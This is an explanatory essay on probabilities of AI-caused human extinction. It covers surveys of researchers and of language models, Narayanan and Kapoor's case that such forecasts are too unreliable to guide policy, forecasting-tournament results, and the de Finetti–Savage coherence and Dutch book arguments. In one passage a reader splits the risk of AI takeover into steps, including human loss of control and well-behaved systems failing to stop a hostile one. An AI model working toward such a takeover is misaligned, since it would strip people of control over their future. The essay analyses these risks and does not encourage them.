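# Declining to put a probability on AI extinction, and the argument that choices reveal one

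## What it means to state, or decline to state, a probability of AI extinction

The probability of AI extinction is an estimate of how likely advanced artificial intelligence is to kill every human being. Many people who use the phrase also count outcomes in which humans survive but permanently lose control of their future. Researchers and journalists often shorten it to "p(doom)". Published estimates range from 0 to 100 percent, and people cite them in arguments over whether governments should slow, license or leave alone the development of the most capable systems.

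Some people decline to give an estimate. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, for example, hold that such probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy. The case against declining draws on work in probability theory by the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti and the American statistician Leonard Savage between the 1930s and the 1950s. They argued that a person who chooses consistently acts as if they held definite odds, even if they never state them. If that is right, a government that declines to put a number on extinction still acts as if it had one.

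### Credence, frequency and odds

"Probability" commonly means either an observed frequency or a credence. If 30 of every 1,000 houses in a district flood in a typical year, the observed frequency of flooding is 3%. A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a number from 0 to 1 or as a percentage. Where a good record exists, a sensible person usually bases their credence on the frequency. Nobody has a record of civilisations that built machines more capable than themselves, so anyone who puts the probability of AI extinction at 10% is reporting a credence.

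Such a credence is also hard to check. If a forecaster says "10%" about each of a hundred separate events, anyone can score the forecasts by counting how many of the events happen. A single event can't be scored this way. If humanity survives the century, that will be compatible with a credence of 1%, 10% or 50%, and if humanity goes extinct, nobody will be alive to check the forecast.

Odds are another way to express a probability. The odds in favour of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, p / (1 − p), and odds of o convert back to a probability of o / (1 + o). A credence of 10% corresponds to odds of 0.1 / 0.9, or 1 to 9; 50% is 1 to 1, and 1% is 1 to 99. Someone who bets $1 on an event at odds of nine to one against wins $9 if it happens and loses the dollar if it does not, and over many such bets they break even if the probability is 10%. Some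 writers on AI risk prefer the logarithm of the odds ("log-odds"), because a given piece of evidence multiplies the odds by the same factor whatever odds a person starts with, and so shifts their log-odds by the same amount. Going from 1% to 2% roughly doubles the odds, as does going from 50% to 67%.

Credences bear on policy because they combine with values to give each option an expected utility, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over the outcomes. Suppose a flood would destroy 50 units of value, and a town can build a barrier that is certain to stop it but uses up 2 units. If the town council's credence in a flood is 10%, not building has an expected utility of 0.1 × (−50) + 0.9 × 0 = −5, while building comes to −2 whether or not there is a flood, so the council should build. At a credence of 1%, the figures are −0.5 and −2, so the council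 should not build. The two options tie at 4%, where 0.04 × 50 = 2.

That calculation requires a starting credence, which may not exist. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the American economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know the odds or can calculate them, as in roulette, from uncertainty, where no single probability is available or warranted. Many people who decline to give a probability of AI extinction would class it as uncertainty.

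### How far the published estimates spread

The most cited figures come from a series of surveys by the research group AI Impacts. The 2023 round, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024), surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. One question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very large numbers. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes four differently worded variants of the question, three with a median of 5% and one with a median of 10%.

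In November 2026 the psychologist Kauk put the same question, word for word, to 241 large language models (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) from 33 developers (Kauk, 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). Kauk asked each model five times for a probability, a 90% interval around it, the most likely cause and a short explanation, then averaged the answers.

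The models' median estimate was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of their estimates fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. For the human researchers, the middle 90% ran from 0% to 70%, and the full range was 0% to 100%. The standard deviation, which measures how far answers spread around their mean, was 4.6 percentage points for the models and 23.0 for the people. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, with the typical figure rising from 7.0% at the low end of the price range to 13.2% at the high end. Letting a model reason for longer hardly changed its estimate but raised the top of the interval.

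This agreement among models is weak evidence about the risk itself. The 241 systems have overlapping training data, and about 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgments and plausibly reflect an average of what humans have written, shaped by alignment training. Kauk also warns that model outputs are not beliefs, so the stated probabilities may not reflect any credence.

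The human figures in the comparison are also out of date, because AI Impacts ran a newer round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to the Hungarian business site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the median had risen to 10%, the same as the models', and the mean was 18.3%. The researchers still disagreed widely. Across three versions of the question, 51% gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. Only about a tenth of the people invited replied, and the sample probably underrepresents staff of the leading AI companies, who now publish less at academic venues.

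Individuals' own estimates vary at least as widely. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade was above 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) gives 10% to 20% for Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern neural networks, and as much as 20% for Elon Musk. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives higher figures of about 50% for Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and a reported 70% within three years for Marcus Williams of OpenAI.

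These estimates differ partly because they answer different questions. Irving attached no date to his 50%, while Williams's 70% assumes no regulation and no coordinated slowdown. The survey question covers disempowerment as well as death, whereas Hubinger was talking about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel of AI experts about a catastrophe caused by AI in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's probability of that by 2100 as 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and 10% if it progresses rapidly. The assumed speed of progress thus changes the estimate fivefold, yet people seldom mention it when they compare probabilities.

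The result also depends on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that when the organisers of a public event at Harvard asked their audience an adapted version of the survey question, the median answer fell in the 40–60% band. People who attend an event about AI risk are presumably more worried than most, and the organisers had also added the word "unimpeded" to the question, which may have affected the answers.

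### Four things that declining can mean

A person who declines to give a number may have none in mind, or may have one and prefer not to publish it. They may also believe that no number is justified, or that a number should not guide government whether or not it is justified. These positions are easy to confuse, and one person can hold several of them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky comes closest to having no number in mind. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so his reluctance does not come from a lack of concern about the outcome. In a thread reproduced in full on the forum LessWrong, in the post *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, he describes such probabilities as "pretty rough log-odds" and suggests that forcing intuitions into that form may do violence to a mind. He writes that he does not go around forcing his own mind to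 think in those terms.

Yudkowsky makes further complaints in the thread. He argues that a useful figure would depend on what people do about the danger, and that two people with the same number may have very different models of how things work. He also says that most people lack elementary training in calibration, the skill of giving probabilities that match how often things happen, and that the number's actual social role is "some sort of weird astrological sign".

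These are objections to asking for the number and to trading it at parties. They do not imply that no probability exists, and Yudkowsky himself expects the answers to the underlying factual questions to add up, at the very end, to a guess about how reality goes. He would rather ask people what minimum policy they think would prevent extinction. A commenter under the post replied that every policy leaves some probability of extinction, and asked whether "prevent" meant 50%, 10%, 1% or zero. That seems a fair question, because someone who calls a policy sufficient has already decided how much remaining risk is tolerable and judged that the policy gets below it. The post draws a milder lesson from the thread, that most people should give a range and not claim more precision than they can credibly support.

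Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, recalls in the same LessWrong post that he declined to give an interviewer a number. He said he was not particularly confident in his answer, and that the habit of asking people for a number on the spot makes such numbers look more important than they are. The wording suggests that he had an answer. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* has since reported that he puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% or more, which he calls "ridiculously high". He may not have had the same credence when he declined, but the later figure shows how little an observer can infer from a refusal, since a person who won't give a number may be more alarmed than many who will.

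The journalist Alex Kantrowitz wrote in his newsletter Big Technology in September 2026 that the risk of AI killing humanity is "completely unquantifiable". He argues that laboratory staff who estimate it at 10% or more are guessing about what might follow years of further development, and that a percentage makes these guesses look mathematical when they are not. Yet he also thinks it would be unwise to discount the fears completely. These two views are slightly in tension, because giving a danger some weight rules out treating its probability as zero, and a reader may reasonably ask how much weight he means.

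Hinton has much the same doubt but still gives a number. According to IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, he told the BBC in September 2026 that "nobody knows how to estimate it," then called 10% within a decade a not unreasonable estimate. Kantrowitz and Hinton agree that no method exists for calculating the probability. They disagree about whether a person may state one anyway, and so about what basis a credence needs before anyone should voice it.

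People who take the last position may hold a probability of AI extinction, publish it and rely on it in their own decisions, but they deny that it should guide government. A state that restricts what companies and citizens may do owes them reasons they can examine, and another person's degree of belief may not be such a reason. Narayanan and Kapoor are the best-known holders of this view, although they also doubt that such estimates are well founded.

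People who do give a probability do not all favor the same policy. Portfolio reports that in the December 2024 AI Impacts round, 34% of researchers said they would be most optimistic about the next five years if AI developed faster than it does now, 29% preferred the current pace and 34% a slower one. Some of this division must come from disagreement about what would be lost in a slowdown and whether it would work. A policy's expected utility depends on both of these as much as on the probability assigned to extinction.

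A town council that refuses on principle to estimate the chance of a flood must still either build a barrier or go without one. If the barrier costs 2 and a flood without it costs 50, going without is the better choice only if the chance of a flood is below 4%, whether or not the council estimates that chance. Legislators voting on whether to restrict advanced AI face a similar choice, though the costs are far harder to state and a restriction might not work. The question is whether Yudkowsky, Nanda, Kantrowitz or Narayanan and Kapoor have found a way to avoid acting on odds, or only to avoid stating them.

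## The case that AI extinction probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor published the essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* in July 2024, in the newsletter they now call AI as Normal Technology. They argue that the forecasts of AI extinction cited in policy debates are extremely unreliable and lack justification. They call their argument empirical and accept that in theory this could change. They do not claim that the risk is zero, nor do they reject probabilities for events that can happen only once. They write that they largely agree with the blogger Scott Alexander's defence of such probabilities. They object only to governments relying on these forecasts, and accept that forecasting is fine as an academic activity and may be useful to companies and other private decision makers.

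Narayanan and Kapoor begin by imagining that they announce an 80% probability of aliens landing on Earth within ten years. Nobody would take the figure seriously without asking for evidence. People tend to trust percentages because they usually come from a sound method, but a percentage can also be a guess. Narayanan and Kapoor spend most of the essay looking for a method that could support the published figures on AI extinction.

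### Past cases, theory and judgment

Most estimates of risk come from past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers. The group of similar cases used for an estimate is called the reference class. No reference class is uniquely correct, since a driver resembles people in the same city but also people of the same age or with the same car. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the choice might change the insurer's estimate by 20%, which the insurer can tolerate. Choosing a reference class is harder for political events. They quote the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock on the possibility, in 2015, that Greece would leave the euro. An analyst could have treated that as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion.

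For AI extinction, people have proposed the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that kill many people as comparisons. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps anyone judge whether superintelligent AI is possible or whether humans would lose control of it, which is what a forecaster most needs to know. They present this as a difference of degree from the Greek case. The usual answer to people who refuse to give probabilities for unique events is that every event is unique under some description. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) mention this answer in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, then show how forecasters can do better on one-off political events. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept this and still hold that AI extinction is far less like the past than anything on which forecasters have shown skill.

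A good theory can make up for missing records, as it does with asteroids. Nobody has observed an impact large enough to threaten humanity, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate from how frequency changes with energy. They can also use data from nuclear weapons tests and a few assumptions from physics to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and collapse world agriculture. This gives them a defensible probability for an event nobody has observed. The method works because asteroids are a purely physical system, whereas the risk from AI depends on technical progress and on how people govern it. Some researchers have estimated the computing power that human-level AI would need by assuming that it must match the human brain. Even if that assumption held, it wouldn't tell us whether people could keep control of such an AI.

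A reader commenting on the essay in AI Snake Oil, as Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter was then called, raised a difficulty that the essay does not mention. The reader observed that scientists can calculate the danger from asteroids as if nobody would try to deflect one, and then ask how much a deflection programme would help. AI has no such baseline, because there would be no AI without human activity, and companies already try to make their systems controllable because customers want that. Yudkowsky's complaint that a useful figure depends on what people do about the danger therefore matters most to legislators, who need to know how much a particular law would change that figure.

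Another reader estimated the risk of an AI takeover by splitting it into five steps, from the invention of human-level AI to the failure of well-behaved systems to stop a hostile one. The reader gave the steps probabilities of 95%, 65%, 20%, 50% and 15%, each assuming the earlier steps had occurred, for a product of about 0.9%. Splitting up the estimate shows where people disagree, but all five inputs are still guesses, and doubling the last three would make the answer eight times larger. The reader then adjusted the result downwards, towards an initial figure of perhaps 1 in 10,000, partly because detailed predictions about the distant future have a poor record. Someone else objected that a single chain of steps leaves out other routes to disaster.

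Without past cases or a theory, a forecaster has only judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting figures "feelings dressed up as numbers". They think judgment still needs support from past cases or a theory, and that forecasters who cannot explain a figure are asking the public to trust their track record instead.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Narayanan and Kapoor consider it the most elaborate and best-executed exercise of its kind. Its 169 participants were either specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and biological threats, or "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They answered up to 172 questions, worked in teams and wrote out their reasons.

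The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward good forecasts about that year, so they paid bonuses to people who wrote persuasive arguments and accurately predicted what other participants would say, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. Scoring people on how well they predict each other's forecasts, known as reciprocal scoring, assumes that effort brings a forecaster closer to the truth, and that the truth is the best available guide to what other diligent people will answer. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that effort brings forecasters closer to the truth where there is little evidence to find. They add that the published medians now give future participants an easier way to guess what others will say.

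The median AI expert put the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the experts' 25th and 75th percentiles were 0.25% and 12%. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The superforecasters' 75th percentile was 1%, and their 25th was too close to zero to be visible on the institute's graph. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the experts' 75th percentile is at least a hundred times the superforecasters' 25th, even though the participants had spent months trying to persuade each other.

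Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views. They say this would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence methodically, but less so if people look for confirmation when there is little risk of an embarrassing result. In support, they note that the strongest believers in AI risk gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried others were about the long run.

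Estimates may vary widely because one group understands the problem better, so a wide range alone does not show that everyone is guessing. But some of the tournament's other results suggest that the figures reflect general outlook as much as knowledge of AI. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and engineered diseases. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons and found speculation of the sort anyone might offer, with no quantitative models of what would happen once powerful AI existed.

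Recruitment probably raised the experts' figures too. Commenters under the institute's announcement noted that about 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. They added that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Wording had an even larger effect in a separate survey of the public, where asking about extinction in odds rather than percentages lowered the answers by a factor of about a million. An employee of the institute replied that wording would have less effect on experts with settled views and superforecasters used to odds. That seems likely, but nobody in the discussion could say how much less.

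Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, wrote that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to the subject, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good short-term proxies are hard to find. The paper appeared three months before the tournament opened, and two of its authors were among the tournament's organisers. Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* that even survival to 2100 would give little evidence about which group was right. Someone who put the risk of extinction at 3% gives survival a probability of 97%, and someone who put it at 0.4% gives survival 99.6%, so survival would shift the relative odds of the two views by less than 3%.

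### Forecasters F and G

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if extinction forecasts cannot be checked directly, a forecaster's record on other questions cannot show whom to believe either. In their thought experiment, forecasters F and G answer separate sets of questions, each with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always states the true probability. G does too, except that G says 1% when the true probability is below 1%. F is the better forecaster, and Narayanan and Kapoor ask how many forecasts it would take for F to have a 95% chance of outscoring G.

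Two common ways to score a forecast are the log score and the Brier score. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Someone who says 90% scores ln 0.9 = −0.11 if the event occurs and ln 0.1 = −2.30 if it doesn't. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. The same person would score 0.01 or 0.81, and lower Brier scores are better.

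Let ε be G's floor of 0.01. The two forecasters give different probabilities only for the fraction ε of events whose true probability is below the floor. F gains little on these events, because both forecasters say the event will almost certainly not happen and both are nearly always right. F's average advantage on them is of order ε under the log score and ε² under the Brier score. If the true probability is 0.5%, for example, the expected advantage is about 0.0015 under the log score and 0.000025 under the Brier score. Averaged over all events, the advantage is smaller by another factor of ε, so it is of order ε² = 0.0001 under the log score and ε³ = 0.000001 under the Brier score.

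Chance variation can easily mask a gap that small. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance of a single score at about 0.1 under either rule, so the average over N forecasts has a standard deviation of √(0.1/N). F's lead can be detected only when this standard deviation is much smaller than the lead. That requires on the order of 1/ε⁴, or 10⁸, forecasts under the log score and 1/ε⁶, or 10¹², under the Brier score. They conclude that nobody can tell from the record whether a forecaster systematically overestimates rare events.

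That conclusion is too strong, because overall scores are a poor way to detect this fault. The calculations in the rest of this subsection are new and not from the essay. If F and G answered the same questions, chance would affect their scores in mostly the same way, and about 100,000 forecasts would be enough to tell them apart under either scoring rule. A calibration check works even better. An examiner can look only at the events to which G gave a 1% probability and count how many happened. The true probabilities of these events are spread evenly between 0 and 1%, so on average 0.5% of them happen, half as many as G predicts.

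To distinguish a rate of 1% from a rate of 0.5%, with a 5% chance of error in either direction, the examiner needs

n = [1.645 × (√(0.01 × 0.99) + √(0.005 × 0.995)) / 0.005]² ≈ 3,100

forecasts at the floor. Among 3,100 such events, a forecaster whose 1% was accurate would expect 31 to happen, give or take about 5.5, while G would see about 15 or 16, give or take 4. A cut-off near 22 would tell them apart about 19 times in 20. In the essay's set-up only one question in a hundred concerns an event this unlikely, so G would have to answer about 310,000 questions in all, but an examiner could simply ask about unlikely events.

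A few thousand events is still a lot, because their outcomes have to be independent. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) analysed 888,328 forecasts in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, but these covered only 380 questions, and most tournament questions are not about very unlikely events. The required number also grows as the probability falls. Distinguishing a one-in-a-million chance from half that would take about 31 million events. If a forecaster gave 1% only to one-in-a-million events, the error would be easy to detect, because if 1% were right, 300 such events would all pass without incident only about 5% of the time. But if a few such events are mixed in with thousands that really have a 1% chance, they barely change the overall rate at which the events happen.

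The bias that Narayanan and Kapoor describe is detectable for ordinary unlikely events, given enough questions. But nobody can assemble a few hundred resolved questions that resemble AI extinction. Their case against trusting track records therefore depends on the lack of a reference class, and the figures of 10⁸ and 10¹² add little to it.

### What a government owes the people it restricts

People must obey a law even if they reject the forecast behind it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that officials who act on a forecast must be able to explain it to the public, which they can do only if the forecaster has explained it to them. They appeal to the liberal democratic principle that the state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a restriction on releasing AI models openly. The restriction would definitely harm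 those who benefit from open models, and the government would have to justify that harm by citing a speculative danger and a probability that no one can derive.

Narayanan and Kapoor also place the burden of proof on advocates of restriction, who rely on high estimates and so must answer the charge that those estimates are too high. They list reasons why forecasts might be too high: people who believe that AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, forecasters overlap with effective altruists, and in AI safety circles a high number has become a sign of commitment. They acknowledge reasons why forecasts might be too low, but find them less persuasive and set them aside. If anyone used low estimates to argue for restrictions, Narayanan and Kapoor would want those examined just as closely.

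One of the reasons on their list is weak. The log score imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives a zero probability to something that then happens, and they infer that a forecaster with a range in mind should report the high end. In a footnote, they say more carefully that the scoring rule rewards reporting the mean of the range, whereas the median may be closer to what people call a "true belief". But decisions require the mean. Someone who thinks the chance is equally likely to be 2% or one in a million should report about 1% and use that figure to calculate expected utility, so the answer is not inflated even though it is far above the lower possibility.

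Narayanan and Kapoor's concern about the stakes is better founded. Officials may feel that 1% and 0.01% are both small, but in an expected-utility calculation the first makes the danger count a hundred times as much. With billions of lives at stake, even 1% could appear to justify a halt to AI development. As an example of how people misread such figures, they cite Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself a techno-optimist because her probability of doom was only 15%. They consider that about a thousand times too high for the label.

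The principle about reasonable people is harder to assess. Governments often act on uncertain beliefs about one-off events, and Mellers and colleagues mention raising the minimum wage, reducing nuclear stockpiles and brokering a trade deal with China. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the evidence is better in those cases. A harder objection is that the principle seems to protect people on both sides. Someone whom an unrestricted technology might kill can also ask for reasons, and reasonable people reject the belief that the danger is negligible. Several of the essay's first readers made similar points, and one asked whether the uncertainty also applied to Narayanan and Kapoor's own claim that restrictions are likely to increase the risk.

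To place the burden of justification only on those who favor restrictions, Narayanan and Kapoor must also assume that a state needs stronger grounds to restrict people than to leave them exposed to what companies do. Many people accept this for everyday products. It is less obvious for a danger that would fall on everyone, including people who never agreed to it, and better forecasting would not settle whether the assumption holds there.

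### Replies in defence of numbers

Molly Hickman, who co-wrote the tournament paper and later worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, published a reply soon after the essay appeared. She argued that everyone makes claims about the future, and that "negligible" is also a forecast, though a vague one. Numbers let people see what they disagree about and hold each other to account. Many other serious dangers also lack a clear reference class. Countries have used nuclear weapons in only one war, but few people would conclude that governments should stop trying to judge the risk of a second nuclear war.

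Her main example concerns two people who put the probability of AI extinction at one in a million and at 10%. Then an AI-enabled cyberattack shuts down the US power grid for a day. The sceptic, who had thought such an attack 1% likely, raises their estimate of extinction to one in a thousand. The worried person, who had thought it 80% likely, raises theirs only to 10.2%. The figures show why the same news affects them so differently, but the sceptic's are inconsistent. Anyone who gives the attack a 1% chance, and extinction a one-in-a-thousand chance if it happens, must put extinction at 0.01 × 0.001 = 1 in 100,000 or higher before the attack, at least ten times what the sceptic said. Vague words would have hidden the inconsistency, which counts in favour of Hickman's view. Yet the mistake also supports Narayanan and Kapoor's warning that very small probabilities are hard to handle, even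 for people who work with forecasts professionally.

Hickman also values forecasts as a running record. When Metaculus asked in December 2021 whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023, forecasters gave 34% within days, 45% by late January and 70% on 11 February, two weeks before the invasion, while some published commentators were still denying that it would happen. This is good evidence that a crowd can combine scattered signs into a useful number. But the deadline was only about a year away, and many of the forecasters had probably been right and wrong about similar questions before. Narayanan and Kapoor already accept that forecasting works in geopolitics.

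Friedman and colleagues offer more systematic evidence against the call to drop the numbers. Their study opens with the failed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30%, but wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance", which he took as encouragement. To test whether exact figures are informative, the researchers took forecasts that 1,832 people had made between 2011 and 2015 and rounded them to match the vocabulary of intelligence reports. They used two categories for verbs such as "we assess", three for levels of confidence, and seven for standard phrases such as "likely". Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate, and the loss of accuracy did not depend on extreme probabilities, short time horizons or a particular scoring rule.

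The finding refutes the general claim that precision in subjective forecasts never carries information. It also suggests that replacing numbers with words would work especially badly for AI extinction. Seven equal categories would each be about 14 percentage points wide, so the AI experts' 0.25%, 3% and 12% would all fall into the lowest one, hiding their disagreement. But the researchers measured accuracy on questions whose answers became known, so their result cannot show that the difference between 3% and 0.38% for AI extinction carries any information.

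### Forecasts that have come due

By 2025 some of the tournament's short-term questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* covers 38 of the 172. Superforecasters and experts had both underestimated progress in AI. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a probability of only 2.3% and experts 8.6%. Across that result and three benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

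These misses weaken the suggestion that people who forecast AI lean towards alarm, at least about how fast the technology improves. They don't show that anyone underestimated the chance of extinction, which also depends on whether people can control advanced systems. The participants also overestimated progress in at least one other technology. Experts predicted that direct air capture plants would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year by 2024, and superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, but the plants removed 0.01 million.

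Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor had advised anyone who used the tournament's figures at all to prefer those of the superforecasters, citing earlier research in which trained forecasters beat specialists. The 2025 results don't support that preference. Individual participants did far better than educated members of the public but did not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's answers was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's answers. This is evidence against the essay's doubt about whether combining forecasts helps, but only for questions of this kind.

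The institute's results do, however, support the essay's main point. The correlation between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk was close to zero for every risk, and never statistically significant. People who had forecast the next two or three years well did not agree on a probability of extinction. Track records might become informative after 2030, when the next group of questions falls due, but so far they give no reason to trust 3% more than 0.38%, or the reverse.

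Later exercises have not narrowed the disagreement much. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) find that about half the variation in forecasts by experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel comes from differences between experts, and about half from each expert's own uncertainty. A spread of single figures, such as the tournament's quartiles, leaves out each expert's own uncertainty. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) notes the earlier underestimates and reports that the panellists, who include superforecasters, remain far apart. The median forecasts of how many problems AI systems would solve in a hard programming set by 2030 were low, but the quarter of superforecasters with the highest forecasts expected at least 60%.

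Forecasts for a single year look better. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, people's combined predictions for 2025 were about right on benchmarks, too low on the growth of AI companies' revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor had recommended forecasts of this sort, about capabilities and economic effects, as a better use of the method, but they cautioned that a benchmark score may reveal little about what a system can do at work.

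### The authors' position in 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor have not withdrawn the argument. On an index of their writing updated in 2026, they list the essay among the "foundational essays" that contain their framework for understanding AI. In an interview with Yascha Mounk the same year, Narayanan included existential threats among the "valid things to worry about" and said he was glad people were researching them. He expects AI to change society over decades, which he thinks leaves time for the normal tools of policy.

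They have shifted their emphasis from forecasts to the downsides of government power. In May 2026 they published an essay with the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, which deals mainly with cyberattacks and biological weapons. They accept that precaution is sometimes warranted, but ask for stronger justification when a government restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens companies for what others might do with their products, or bypasses the normal legislative process. This version of the 2024 legitimacy argument does not depend on anyone's probability of extinction.

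They still prefer measures that would help across a wide range of risks. One of the 2024 commenters had doubted that this preference could settle every case, because preparing for one future sometimes makes another worse. The commenter wrote that any way of choosing between those futures "will reflect a decision about likelihood", even if the person choosing insists that they are uncertain.

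## The coherence argument of de Finetti and Savage

The commenter claims that any way of choosing between futures reflects a decision about likelihood. Several mathematicians tried to prove a similar claim. Frank Ramsey, a philosopher and mathematician at Cambridge, gave an early version in his essay "Truth and Probability", written in 1926. De Finetti arrived at the same idea independently in Italy and published its best-known statement in 1937. Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) extended the idea from bets for money to choices of every kind.

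De Finetti wanted a theory of probability that covered events that can happen only once. *On the Logical Structure of de Finetti's Notion of Event* explains that he counted a person's degrees of belief about such an event as probabilities if they were coherent, even without repeated trials. He also denied that objective probabilities exist. In his view, someone can have a probability for AI extinction despite the lack of past cases, and if they put it at 3%, that figure is their own degree of belief, not an estimate of a true value.

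De Finetti insisted that someone must be able to verify whether the event happened. Berkovitz explains in *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability* that nobody can settle a bet on an unverifiable event, so nobody ever loses one, and de Finetti's test for coherence cannot be applied. Human extinction is an awkward case because no human could verify it afterwards. But de Finetti accepted highly idealised kinds of verification and never tried to define the term.

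### A price for both sides of a bet

Suppose a ticket pays $1 if a certain catastrophe happens before 2050 and nothing if it doesn't. The catastrophe has to leave survivors, because nobody could collect after human extinction. De Finetti asks a person to name a price for the ticket. An opponent then decides whether the person must buy or sell the ticket at that price.

Because the opponent chooses whether to buy or sell, the person has a reason to name the price they think the ticket is worth. Suppose their credence in the catastrophe is 10%, so the $1 ticket is worth $0.10 to them. If they name $0.04, the opponent can buy the ticket, and they will have sold it for $0.06 less than it is worth to them. If they name $0.25, the opponent can make them buy it, and they will have overpaid by $0.15. In general, a person with credence p who names a price of q risks an expected loss of |p − q| on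 each $1 ticket, which is zero only when q = p. Pawitan and Lee (2021), in *On rereading Savage*, compare this to sharing a cake by having one person cut it and the other choose first.

The method works only if the person values money in proportion to its amount, which is roughly true of small sums but not of life-changing ones. If the sums are too small, though, people may not care enough to answer carefully. The person must also be unable to predict what the opponent will do. Someone with a credence of 10% who expects the opponent to buy at any price below $0.30 does best to say $0.29. Finally, the person must accept a single price for buying and selling, a condition that many defenders of Knightian uncertainty reject.

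### The Dutch book

A second ticket pays $1 if the catastrophe does not happen. The person names $0.10 for the ticket on the catastrophe and $0.80 for the ticket on its absence. Either price might seem reasonable on its own, and someone might make the two prices add up to less than $1 on purpose, to allow for how little they know. The opponent buys both tickets for $0.90. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the opponent collects $1 and the person loses $0.10 whether or not the catastrophe happens.

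A Dutch book is a set of bets that a person would accept at their own prices but that together lose them money whatever happens. Suppose the person prices two opposite tickets, exactly one of which will pay $1. If the prices add up to less than $1, an opponent can buy both tickets from them, and if they add up to more, the opponent can sell them both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the example of someone who prices each ticket at $0.51, so they pay $1.02 for the pair and are certain to get back exactly $1. The person avoids a sure loss only if the two prices add up to $1.

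The same method yields the other rules of probability. If someone prices a ticket at −$0.05, the opponent takes it, and the person pays $0.05 to give away a ticket that might also cost them a dollar. So no price can be negative. If someone prices a ticket on an event that is certain to happen at $0.95, the opponent buys it and makes $0.05. If they price it at $1.05, the opponent sells it to them and makes the same amount. So the price of such a ticket must be $1.

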